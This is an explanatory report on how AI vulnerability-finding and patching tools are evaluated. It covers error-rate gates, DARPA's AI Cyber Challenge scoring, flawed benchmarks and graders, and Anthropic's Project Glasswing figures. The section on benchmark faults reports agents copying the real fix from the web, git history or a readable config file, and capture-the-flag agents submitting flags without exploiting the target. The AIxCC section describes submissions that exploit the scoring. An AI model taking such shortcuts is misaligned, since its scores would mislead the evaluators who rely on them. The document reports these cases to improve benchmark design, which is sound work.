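Users can justify different limits because errors have different consequences for them. A finding is worth reviewing if the precision multiplied by the value of catching a real flaw exceeds the cost of one review. In the Contrast Security example quoted by Stenberg, a review cost about $36. At a base rate of 0.1%, a tool at AWS's limits produces 112 findings for each real flaw, or about $4,000 of review. A bank might pay that to catch a serious flaw in its payment system. A volunteer maintainer who needs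 four hours for each report would spend 56 eight-hour days to find one flaw, and at curl that flaw would usually be rated LOW.

Equal limits on the two errors also imply a judgement about how bad each error is. As flaws get rarer, each extra percentage point of FPR produces more false alarms, and each extra point of FNR misses fewer flaws. At a base rate of 50%, the two matter equally if a missed flaw is as bad as one wasted review. At 0.1%, a missed flaw has to be 999 times as bad. That may be about right for serious flaws in important software, but the user should make that judgement deliberately.

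A gate could also use the error rate of human testers as its pass mark, to show whether a tool is no worse than the people it assists or replaces. There is little evidence for choosing that limit. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI agents now discover and validate vulnerabilities as correctly as experts do. But they measure correctness as precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, which doesn't show how often experts report flaws in safe code. About 15% of the reports curl received in 2024 were vulnerabilities. Those reports came mostly from people, but anyone could submit one, and professional testers may do much better. Setting a human standard would require giving professionals the same controls as the tool, with the same time limit and without telling them which cases are safe.

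### Gates that limit false alarms

Google applies a 10% limit to a different quantity from AWS. According to Sourcegraph's *Notes on code security at Google*, a new check in the company's code-scanning platform must produce less than 10% "effective false positives", which are warnings on which developers take no positive action. The limit applies to the share of warnings rather than the share of safe cases, so it requires roughly 90% precision. By the table above, a tool that finds 90% of flaws would need an FPR of about 1.1% to meet the limit at a base rate of 10%, and about 0.01% at a base rate of 0.1%.

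Google's measure relies on developers' reactions to warnings, so nobody has to label code as safe. Developers give feedback through "Not useful" and "Please fix" buttons, and the teams responsible improve or remove unhelpful checks. However, the measure tracks whether a warning was useful, not whether it was correct. A harmless warning counts as a success if it prompts a developer to tidy the code, and a real vulnerability counts as a false positive if everyone ignores it.

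VB100 has the clearest published limits on both missed malware and false alarms. The certification tests whether a product can detect common Windows malware without running it. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors* requires a product to detect at least 75% of the malicious files and flag at most 0.05% of the clean ones. The grades in *VB100 Methodology* run from D at 75% detection to A+ at 99.5%, but a product over the false-alarm limit gets an F regardless of how much malware it detects.

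The limit on misses is 500 times as loose as the limit on false alarms, which makes sense when almost every file on an ordinary computer is harmless. On a machine with 200,000 clean files, an FPR of 0.05% means 100 false alarms, and an FPR of 10% would mean 20,000.

Virus Bulletin's *VB100 methodology* explains in an overview of version 1.1 that VB100 originally allowed no errors, then changed to allow at most 0.5% missed malware and 0.01% false positives "to better reflect real-world usage". The clean set for that version had about 100,000 files, so the limit allowed about 10 false alarms. Since then, the allowance for misses has grown 50-fold and the allowance for false alarms only fivefold. AMTSO (2025), an association that sets standards for testing security products, lists version 1.7 of the method for the 2026 tests.

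Nobody has a comparable set of negative controls for vulnerabilities. An antivirus tester can collect clean files from well-known legitimate programs, but a well-known program can contain undiscovered flaws, as AISLE's findings in curl showed. Without tens of thousands of reliable controls, a benchmark gate can't establish an FPR of 0.01%. A system that has to search whole projects with few false reports will also need a finding gate, such as a proof checked by ordinary code.

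### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, put a price on wrong submissions instead of setting a limit. In its final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source projects for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out what the systems could submit for each challenge:

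- A proof of vulnerability that reliably crashed the program was worth up to 2 points.
- A patch that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests was worth up to 6.
- A correct verdict on whether a scanner's alert was valid was worth up to 1.
- A bundle linking items that concerned the same flaw earned up to 7 points, or lost up to 4 if any link was wrong.

Apart from bundles, submissions lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy multiplier:

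accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate submissions. Proofs that didn't crash the program and patches that fixed nothing counted as inaccurate. Duplicate proofs that worked and patches that failed only the functional tests counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate.

| Accurate share of submissions, r | Multiplier |
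|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 |
| 50% | 0.9375 |
| 40% | 0.8704 |
| 25% | 0.6836 |
| 10% | 0.3439 |

Suppose a system immediately submits proofs and patches for three flaws and links them correctly in three bundles. The proofs earn 6 points, the patches 18 and the bundles 12, for a total of 36 from nine accurate submissions. If the system also submits nine proofs that don't work, r falls to 50% and the score drops by 2.25 points to 33.75. That drop is slightly more than the 2 points that one working proof earns.

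The guide says the multiplier should discourage brute-force guessing, but it does so only weakly. If the same system had instead sent ten guessed patches, only one of which worked, the total before the multiplier would be 42, r would be 10 out of 19, and the score would rise from 36 to about 39.9. A maintainer who received those ten patches would probably penalize the nine bad ones more heavily than the score does. The rules separately asked teams not to exploit loopholes in the scoring.

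Even this mild penalty changed the ranking. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that only 31.7% of the patches submitted by the security company Theori were accurate. Theori lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished third with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4. Without any penalties, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits, with about 227 points to 220. Trail of Bits (2025), also a security company, put its own accuracy at 90%, a level at which the multiplier barely reduces the score. Most of Theori's invalid submissions came in bursts on a few challenges. Because the multiplier applied to each challenge separately, a burst reduced only the score for that challenge.

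Because the scoring treated duplicates as neutral, the system from a team called Lacrosse sent more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw and lost only 1.1 points to the multiplier over the whole final. Varied proofs of one flaw do help to test patches, as the organisers reasoned, but a maintainer would still have to work out that all 1,200 describe the same bug.

The final also contained a small set of negative controls: 5 of the 13 scanner alerts the systems had to judge were invalid. Calling every alert valid would have given 8 correct answers. The two teams with the most verdicts on record, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, relied mainly on a model's judgement and got 10 and 9 right. Trail of Bits and the winner, Team Atlanta, called an alert valid only when it matched a working proof and otherwise gave no verdict, so they never identified an alert as false. Team Atlanta still matched two invalid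 alerts to its proofs by mistake. Each verdict was worth at most one point and Team Atlanta won with 392.8, so this part of the test could hardly affect the ranking. Five invalid alerts were also too few to measure an error rate.

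## How can a benchmark or its grader be wrong?

A pass or a fail means little if the benchmark's labels are wrong, if the agent can get the answers without doing the work, or if the grader (the code or person that scores each attempt) gets the score wrong. Researchers documented all of these faults in 2026. Much of their evidence comes from repair tests, in which an agent receives a known flaw and writes a patch. Repair scores are weak evidence of how well a tool finds flaws, but most of these faults could also occur in a discovery benchmark.

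### Fixed code that still has a flaw

*Security Is Relative* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the system that scored 64% on PrimeVul's pairs. The system also flagged 97 of the roughly 430 fixed functions, and the benchmark counted each as a false positive. Wang and Huang read through the 97 and judged that 17 pointed to real security concerns.

One was in QEMU, where the system reported that the fixed function did not detect a buffer that is too short. The developers had left a note in that function reminding themselves to add this check. In the multimedia software Gpac, the patch made a buffer larger but then copied text into it without checking the length, which created a new overflow.

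Wang and Huang were judging their own system's errors, so they had a reason to judge them leniently. The QEMU note shows that the developers knew about a gap, but not that an attacker could exploit it. The Gpac label may be correct for the original flaw, since the new overflow is a different flaw.

Still, a few wrong labels can distort a score badly. Seventeen out of 430 is about 4%. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's negative controls contain a flaw, and a tool has a true FPR of 1% and a recall of 90%. It flags 1% of the 96% that are safe and 90% of the 4% that are not, so its measured FPR is 0.96% + 3.6%, or about 4.6%. Nearly four in five of its "false alarms" would be correct warnings, and a tool that missed those flaws would get a better score.

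PrimeVul also contains two entries with identical code and opposite labels. Both are the function gen_assignment() from mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. One is labelled safe because it contains the fix for CVE-2022-0717, and the other is labelled vulnerable because it still has CVE-2022-1276. A tool that gives the same verdict on both will get exactly one right. Such conflicts are rare. Wang and Huang found only 10 cases in the test set where functions from the same project were more than 75% alike but had opposite labels.

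A benchmark can also list a flaw that isn't real. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed EVMBench, a smart-contract benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm. It judged that some of the flaws the benchmark lists as high-severity are invalid. A tool that correctly ignores such a flaw loses a point.

### Answers within the agent's reach

In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), Le, Shi and Xing of Northwestern University assembled 112 past security bugs from 84 open-source projects and had agents repair them. They also recorded how an agent can obtain the developers' own fix if the test setup allows it. These runs used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers excluded the setups that allowed this from their main results.

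In one run the agent had web access. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the real fix. In another run, the agent had the project's full git history, which records every change to the code. The bug description mentioned an earlier issue, so the agent searched the history for that issue's number and found a change that it copied almost line for line. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would have done the same.

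The third leak came from an early version of the harness, which gave the agent administrator rights. The agent opened a configuration file that listed the location of the real fix, and its patch was identical to the developers'.

Blocking only one of these routes isn't enough, because an agent without a web search tool can still download a page from the command line. The researchers' normal setup turns off the web tools, replaces the project's history with a single entry and keeps the answer files where the agent can't read them.

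A discovery benchmark built from old vulnerabilities has the same leaks, since a public notice often names the faulty function and the project's history shows the lines that fixed it. These leaks also spoil negative controls, because an agent that finds the commit that repaired a function can call the function safe without understanding why. The leaks raise the agent's recall and lower its FPR, so a gate with limits on both errors would not detect the problem.

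A method can also give the model the answer by design. In Wang and Huang's system, one agent writes a rule for secure behaviour after seeing the vulnerable code, the fixed code and the description of the flaw. Another agent then judges each version against that rule. The system got 275 of 427 pairs right (64%) with the rule and 85 (20%) without it. Wang and Huang say this is not leakage, because the judging agent never sees the two versions side by side. But a tool searching for unknown flaws has no fixed version to derive a rule from, so the 64% shows how well models check code against a known requirement. Even without the rule, the system benefited from the answer, because another agent had used it to cut each function down to the relevant lines.

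### Answers from memory

An agent cut off from the internet may still have seen the fix in training. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in an older set of 300 repair tasks in C and C++. They compared the agents' patches with the developers' fixes using their own similarity score, which ignores superficial differences such as comments and the wording of error messages. On average, 25% of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the developers'. The share was 11% when the models had no agent tools and saw only the code around the flaw.

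A capable agent could write nearly the same patch without having seen it, because there are only a few sensible ways to add a missing length check. Shen and colleagues treat close matches as likely memorised and suggest that the wider context helps an agent recall more, but the extra tools may also have helped the agents work out the right fix. The 25% is therefore better read as the share of patches that could have been memorised.

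Their new benchmark, also called PatchBench, makes it less useful for a model to remember the original patch. They moved each old flaw into a newer version of the same project, then renamed variables and rearranged the surrounding code so that the historical patch no longer worked. The same method would suit a discovery benchmark, where a model might remember which function had the flaw. It would also help with negative controls, since a model may recognise the fixed version of a well-known function.

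### A flag obtained another way

In capture-the-flag exercises, a solver breaks into a practice target to recover a hidden string, called the flag. Most benchmarks built from these exercises check only whether the string is correct. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 exercises. A Claude model and a GPT model each labelled the steps in every record. The study counted a flag as backed by an attack only if it came from the target after a step that had actually exploited the target.

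Depending on the benchmark, 62% to 87% of the recovered flags were backed by an attack. Some of the others could be read without one. Counting only the flags backed by an attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the ranking of the models. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60 overall and about zero on one of the four benchmarks, although rankings of only six models change easily.

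Shortcuts caused only part of the drop. Human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's own reasoning and judged that the agent had worked out 115 of them and remembered 9. The stricter score gave no credit for any of these flags, though reasoning out the answer may be a fair way to solve some puzzles. The method can also miss some use of memory, because an agent that remembers a published solution and carries it out leaves much the same record as one that discovered the attack.

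Milner and colleagues also cite results from CTFusion, a project that tests agents on live competitions. The agents solved 14.4% of the exercises in a reused public benchmark but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions.

When a benchmark uses planted secrets to check an agent's findings, a tester can run the agent on a copy of the target without the intended flaw. If the agent still returns the secret, it has another way to reach it, which may be a second real flaw or a mistake in the setup.

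### Tests that check too little

The mruby flaw CVE-2022-1276 shows why stopping a crash is weak evidence of a repair. mruby translates a program into simple instructions and then runs them. The translator is supposed to pack a function call's arguments into a single list if there are 15 or more. In one type of assignment, it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part that runs the instructions expected a list, so it treated an ordinary value as one and read memory it shouldn't have.

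The crash therefore appears in a different part of mruby from the mistake. The developers corrected the threshold in the translator. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped that crash, but the arguments were still not packed into a list, so similar assignments could crash elsewhere. If the first argument was itself a list, mruby would treat it as the full set of arguments and silently produce a wrong result.

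PatchBench has 213 tasks of this kind, all chosen because the real fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. Shen and colleagues tested each patch in three ways. They ran the original crashing input, then many variations of it, and finally harmless inputs and the project's own tests, to see whether the patched program still behaved like a correctly repaired one. Eleven agents attempted the tasks, and five of them illustrate the results:

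| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Stopped the related crashes too | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck (Theori) with GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
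| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The average solve rate was 1.83 times as high when only the original crash was checked as it was under the full set of checks. OpenHands with GPT-5 beat Buttercup by 24 points on the original crash, but the two were level on the full set of checks.

The factor of 1.83 would probably be smaller on ordinary flaws, because the tasks were chosen so that patching the crash site is the wrong repair. The full test can also be too strict, since a reasonable patch would fail if it handled some input differently from the reference patch.

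Le and colleagues found a similar gap without choosing their bugs this way. They ran the agents' patches against the tests that maintainers had added with each real fix. Claude Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in 60.7%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.0, the figures were 77.7% and 43.8%.

In one case, PHP's range() function, which makes a list of numbers, crashed when given a number and an empty list. The maintainers' fix still accepts a number paired with a numeral in quotation marks, which PHP has always allowed. A more defensive patch rejects such pairs with an error. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but only the maintainers' new test detects the difference.

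A discovery benchmark has a similar flaw if it credits any crash in the right program or any finding that names the right file. CyberGym avoids the first problem by also running each proof of concept on the fixed version.

### Graders that fail good answers

A grader can also reject a correct answer. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) describes such a fault in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 web applications with known flaws. After each attack, a small program inside the test checks whether the agent achieved one of eight objectives. According to Bulanek, if that program crashes, the harness records the attack as failed.

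He says he could trigger this without a model. The grader correctly reported no attack on an untouched target and accepted the benchmark's own reference solution for one flaw. But when he left a single defunct process on the target, as a real attack might, the grader crashed and the harness recorded a failure. He also found checks that could wait forever for an answer. He says he reported the problems to the benchmark's developers and proposed a fix.

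Bulanek argues that this bias works against the strongest agents, because a successful attack is more likely to disrupt the target. That is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how many scores it affected. He runs Penetrify, which sells automated security tests, so he has some interest in showing that low scores are the grader's fault. In his examples, the agents had reported serious findings, but that doesn't prove they met an objective. He acknowledges that on other targets the grader worked and correctly rejected agents that had found a flaw but met none of the objectives.

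Repair benchmarks have similar faults. In Fiber, a Go web framework, an agent wrote a correct fix and, as instructed, added a test for it. The maintainers' test changed the same file, so the harness could not insert it and scored the fix as a failure. Le and colleagues say such collisions can affect up to 32% of the cases in a run. They now restore the test files before grading.

They also noticed that some runs were unusually slow. Before running each command, Claude Code tried to check its safety with a second model. Their setup did not connect to that model, so every command waited about 120 seconds for a reply. An agent that ran out of time because of this would appear unable to solve the task.

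A different benchmark, also named *CVE-Bench*, evaluates models' repairs to 20 flaws in Python projects. In May 2026 its developer corrected five tests that had rejected valid fixes. The models' scores rose by 3 to 7 points. Their ranking stayed the same, but some differences between their scores became statistically significant.

### The dispute over 1Password's patching study

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet suggesting that AI-written security patches are usually defective. They chose six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May, all of which needed complicated fixes, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 make 6,480 attempts to fix them, with instructions of varying quality. Some instructions were deliberately wrong, to imitate developers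 who misunderstand a flaw.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) excludes 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look up the real fix. Of the remaining attempts, 26.0% removed the flaw without side effects, 20.1% removed it but changed how the software behaved, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. Models repaired the flaw cleanly in 31% of attempts with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance.

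Trail of Bits called the benchmark misleading in September. Wheeler summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and the models used their default reasoning settings rather than the highest. Trail of Bits counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the attack supplied with the task, but it calls that figure far too generous as a measure of repair, because a patch can block one attack without removing the flaw.

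Davi Ottenheimer adds in *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, on the flyingpenguin blog, that the study has no human baseline. He says that in the two codebases where readers can check, the first human fix was defective too. Hussain (2026) criticises the paper's arithmetic, thin citations and claim that there was very little earlier work in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*.

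Trail of Bits also has a stake in the argument, because it was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, an AI patching initiative, and the 1Password paper criticises two of that initiative's patches. Hussain, who used to work at Trail of Bits, adds that the paper's authors did too.

The figures of 26% and 86% are compatible because they measure different things. The gap between them resembles the one in PatchBench, where agents stopped far more crashes than they properly repaired. The criticism of the prompts is fair if someone quotes 26% as the success rate of a well-run patching tool, because an average over good and bad instructions depends on how many bad ones the researchers included. The criticism matters less for the 31% that the study found with correct guidance, although that result still comes from default settings and some restrictive test conditions.

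The 6,080 scored attempts also cover only six vulnerabilities, and success varied widely among them, so the results are weak evidence about other flaws. According to Wheeler, news reports often left out that the flaws were complex. Both models also graded every patch, and people reviewed their disagreements. If both models accepted the same bad patch or rejected the same good one, the error would not have been flagged for human review.

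1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce. It has published all 6,480 patches, so outsiders can regrade them.

### Auditing a grader

Testers can find many of these faults by submitting answers whose correct verdict they already know. They need both correct answers and incorrect ones, such as an empty submission, because a grader that gives every answer the same verdict can pass a test that uses only one kind.

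| Answer submitted | Correct verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The known solution | Accept | A broken target, a wrong label or a faulty test |
| Nothing, on an untouched target | Reject | A secret in plain view or a test that always passes |
| A plausible wrong answer | Reject | A test that checks too little |
| A correct answer that differs from the known one | Accept | A test that demands the developers' exact solution |
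| The known solution, on a target that the attack has disrupted | Accept | A grader that crashes after a real success |

For a discovery benchmark, the known solution is a correct finding with its proof. A useful wrong answer for testing the grader is the same finding submitted against the fixed version. An empty report should score zero for recall and raise no false alarms, while a report that flags every case should find every flaw and raise a false alarm on every control.

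The audit has to cover every case, because each has its own target and often its own test. Le and colleagues included a bug in their set only if the developers' fix built correctly, stopped the crash and passed all the tests. This check catches broken cases but misses overly strict tests, such as the five in the Python benchmark that accepted the developers' fixes and rejected other valid ones. Checking only the untouched target and the reference solution can also miss faults in the grader. Bulanek reported that the CVE-Bench grader judged both correctly and crashed only after he disturbed the target.

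If a grader crashes, the harness should stop the run or send the case for review, and should never count the crash as a miss. People should also read a random sample of the recorded failures. If they check 59 and the grader was right on all of them, they can be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than 5% of all recorded failures.

Testers need to check separately whether the model remembers a vulnerability. They can give it only a project's name and version and ask where the flaw is. If it names the right function, it probably remembers the vulnerability. They can also compare its scores on the original code and on a rewritten copy that behaves the same way. A much lower score on the copy would suggest that the model relied on memory, although rewriting can also make the code harder to follow.

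## What should a report of AI-found vulnerabilities state?

A company that announces a total of AI-found vulnerabilities may be counting flaws that a model has reported but no one has checked, flaws that experts have reproduced, or flaws that maintainers have fixed. In May 2026, Anthropic's figures for open-source software ranged from 23,019 by the first definition to 97 by the last. To judge such a total, a reader needs to know which stage it comes from and how findings got from one stage to the next.

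### From 23,019 candidates to 1,094 serious flaws

Anthropic's May 22, 2026 update on Project Glasswing reports what Claude Mythos Preview found in more than 1,000 open-source projects. It is one of the few announcements detailed enough for readers to follow the count of vulnerabilities from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Findings | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as a vulnerability | 23,019 | The model |
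| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model |
| Assessed, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 | Six outside security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | The same assessors |
| Judged real and also high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | The same assessors |

The 90.6% is the precision of the assessed findings, since 165 of the 1,752 were false. The assessors judged another 493 to be real flaws but less serious than the model had rated them. The model overrated the severity of a real flaw about three times as often as it reported a flaw that didn't exist.

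Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings, which gives 3,873. From this, it projected that Mythos Preview was on track to have surfaced nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, even if it found nothing more.

If the 1,752 were a random sample, chance would add little uncertainty. The usual 95% margin for a share p measured on n cases is

margin = 1.96 × √(p · (1 − p) / n)

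With p at 0.906 and n at 1,752, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. For the 62.4% figure it is 2.3 points, which would put the projection between about 3,730 and 4,010.

However, Anthropic does not say how it chose the 1,752. If the firms started with findings that came with a working proof or looked most convincing, assessors would confirm a smaller share of the remaining 4,450. If they confirmed only 31% of those as serious, half the rate for the 1,752, the total would be about 2,480 instead of 3,873. The projection could also be too low, for example if Anthropic sent the firms the cases it was least sure about.

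If the firms assessed 400 of the remaining 4,450, drawn at random, they would come close to settling this, because they would know the share of serious flaws among the 4,450 to within about 5 percentage points. A much larger sample chosen in the same way as the existing one would not settle it.

### Findings that the 90.6% does not cover

The rate covers only findings that the model rated high or critical, not the 16,817 it rated medium or low. Anthropic's public dashboard for the same day lists 1,900 reviewed findings of all severities, 148 more than the 1,752 high and critical ones in the update. If the 1,900 include those 1,752, assessors had reviewed fewer than 1% of the medium and low findings.

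The 90.6% rate also does not describe most of the reports maintainers received. By that day Anthropic had sent them 467 reports after the review process that produced the rate and, at their request, 1,129 (71% of the total) without it.

The rate also does not apply to the largest number in the update, the more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found, mostly in the partners' own software. Anthropic says Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with a false positive rate its team considers better than that of human testers, but does not give either rate.

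According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate counts duplicates as real, along with findings the maintainer will not fix. It therefore overstates how many new vulnerabilities need fixing.

### The count six months later

Anthropic has kept updating the dashboard, and the figures for November 2 show how the programme changed:

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
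| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The rise from 90.8% to 94.2% is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. The May figures cover only Mythos Preview, while the November figures also include other Claude models. The mix of projects and severities may also have changed, and so may the way Anthropic selects findings for review. Reviewers had still seen only 17% of the candidates.

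Three of the November totals were lower than October's because Anthropic found that many of its reported findings duplicated each other. It stopped counting the duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, and explained the change on the site. This is good practice, but the duplicates are also a reason to doubt that the May projection of 3,900 refers to 3,900 different flaws.

The dashboard also has a ledger with 7,349 entries, which publishes a hash for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code calculated from the finding's full text. Anyone who later receives the text can recalculate the hash and confirm that the finding has not changed since the hash was published. The hash does not show whether the finding is correct, and the ledger cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because it leaves out candidates that Anthropic never planned to report.

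Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 464 of the 1,871 November reports that a firm had reviewed (25%) and 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly (5%). Their split differs slightly from the dashboard's. The review may not explain the difference in fix rates, because Anthropic gave priority to severe findings when choosing what to review, and maintainers would probably fix those first anyway. Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer reports, had 82 of 87 fixed.

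### Published entries and confirmed attacks

A published CVE record is stronger evidence than a model's verdict, because the organisation that issued it has accepted that a vulnerability exists. An attack by criminals is even stronger evidence that the flaw matters. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security company VulnCheck, counts both. It combines Garrity's own record of Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, and compares them with VulnCheck's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

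By mid-2026, 1,061 vulnerabilities had been attributed to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for all vulnerabilities in the period. Of Anthropic's findings, 126 had become published CVE records, and attackers had used one of those, a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read the database without logging in.

Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not match the hype. The figures fit that reading, but they are uncertain. The 1.3% is based on only fourteen cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Garrity also points out that attacks often come to light months after publication, so the share for recent flaws will probably rise. The count also depends on someone having recorded that AI was involved, and Lbath and colleagues report that most CVE records name no tool. They found 2,290 records naming an AI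 system as the finder in the first ten months of 2026, and treat that as a lower bound.

*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the comparison of 126 CVE records with 23,019 findings. That comparison is harder to defend because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, so nobody had had a chance to issue records for them. The 126 records are about 8% of the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by May, and many of those reports were only weeks old. By November the dashboard listed 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, though one finding can have both.

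Garrity had made a more lasting criticism in June, when he pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger showed severity ratings from the model, the firm and the maintainer but not the factors behind them. Without those factors, a reader can see that the model rated a flaw higher than the firm did, but not whether the model misjudged how easy the attack was or how much damage it would do. He also complained that Anthropic was not updating the ledger, but it now does.

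Counts of published CVEs can also leave out most of the reports that maintainers handle. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* reports that OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports of all kinds in 12 months, and that 43 of them, roughly one in ten, led to a published CVE. This fraction is not precision in Anthropic's sense, since a real bug may not deserve a CVE. But every report took an engineer's time, and according to the article, showing that a bug can't be exploited is often harder than confirming that it can.

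### A scale for autonomy, correctness and evidence

Announcements like these are hard to compare because they mix up how much the system did alone, how often it was right, and who says so. Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, grade these separately in their November 2026 survey:

- Autonomy runs from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works through many of them over long periods. At A4 it completes the task on a given target with no human help. A person who checks the results afterwards does not lower the grade.
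- Correctness is the share of delivered results that the recipient accepts, where the recipient can be the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer. At C0 most results do not hold up, and at C1 most do. C2 means that they hold up as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 is the same precision on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years.
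- Evidence is E1 if only the system's builder reports the result, E2 if the builder adds details that others can check, such as named targets or logs, and E3 if an independent party confirms it.

An autonomy grade counts only at C1 or above, so a system that searches a thousand projects unaided but is mostly wrong gets no credit for autonomy.

The survey concludes that AI agents can find vulnerabilities, and confirm or reject candidates, without human intervention and at expert precision (A4 and C2). It applies this conclusion to every level of access, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one supporting test, 94.5% of the reports that an open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced on a company's production code were correct. Only Mythos Preview, a model restricted to selected partners, reached C3, and that grade is based in large part on the 90.6% from Project Glasswing.

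AI agents did much of the survey's grading, and two of its authors checked the results. When the two first graded the 16 combinations of task and access level themselves, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only 10. They then wrote down their preferences as rules, had the agents grade everything again, and agreed with them on 15. Some of that improvement presumably came from the agents following the authors' preferences, so a different pair of experts might have set the boundaries between levels differently.

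Who receives the findings matters even more. Outside firms accepted about nine in ten of the findings they assessed, but curl's maintainers accepted only 5 of 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities, which would be C0. It is unclear whether C3 would hold if maintainers judged every finding.

Correctness on this scale means precision, because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed in real software. In August, two scanners reported no flaws in curl, so their precision could not be graded, although AISLE soon found flaws that they had missed.

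A scale based on precision favours cautious systems. A system that reports only the ten findings it is most confident in and discards a hundred real ones can earn a C2 grade. Lbath and colleagues record recall separately when a source gives it, but recall does not affect the grade.

### Xint's method and the advice to finders

On May 18, 2026, four days before Anthropic's update, Leano (2026) complained in *Xint's False Positive Rate* that nobody knew the false positive rate of the newest models. He wanted to know how many flaws a model had flagged as severe, how much work it took to check them, and what share were false. He says the false positive rate is below 25% for his own product, Xint, a scanner that grew out of work at Theori, the company that placed third in the AI Cyber Challenge.

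Xint's researchers take the findings that the scanner rates as most severe and try to build a working proof for each, usually in 15 to 20 minutes. A finding counts as false if they do not succeed. Leano gives three examples:

| Project | Severe findings tested | Confirmed by a proof | Share counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| Ghostscript (document software) | 21 | 17 | 19% |
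| Postgres (database) | 27 | 21 | 22% |

Leano's rate is therefore one minus the precision, not a false positive rate measured on safe cases.

Leano says how he picked the findings, which is one clear advantage over Anthropic's May figures. But 13 of the 65 findings were false, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 32% for the rate of false findings, so the true rate could be above 25%. For OpenSSL alone, the interval is about 4% to 43%. Leano presents the three scans as examples and does not say how many others Xint has run or how they turned out.

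The scanner flagged 411 possible vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, of which 394 went untested. Leano acknowledges that false findings may be more common among the less severe ones. At 15 to 20 minutes each, his researchers could test a random 50 of the 394 in about two working days. That would estimate the share of false findings only to within about 14 percentage points, but it would be the first evidence about 96% of the scanner's output.

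Some findings that fail the 20-minute test may be real, so the method may also overstate the error rate. Leano himself argues against aiming for zero false positives, because a team would then miss flaws such as code that is safe in one configuration but unsafe in another.

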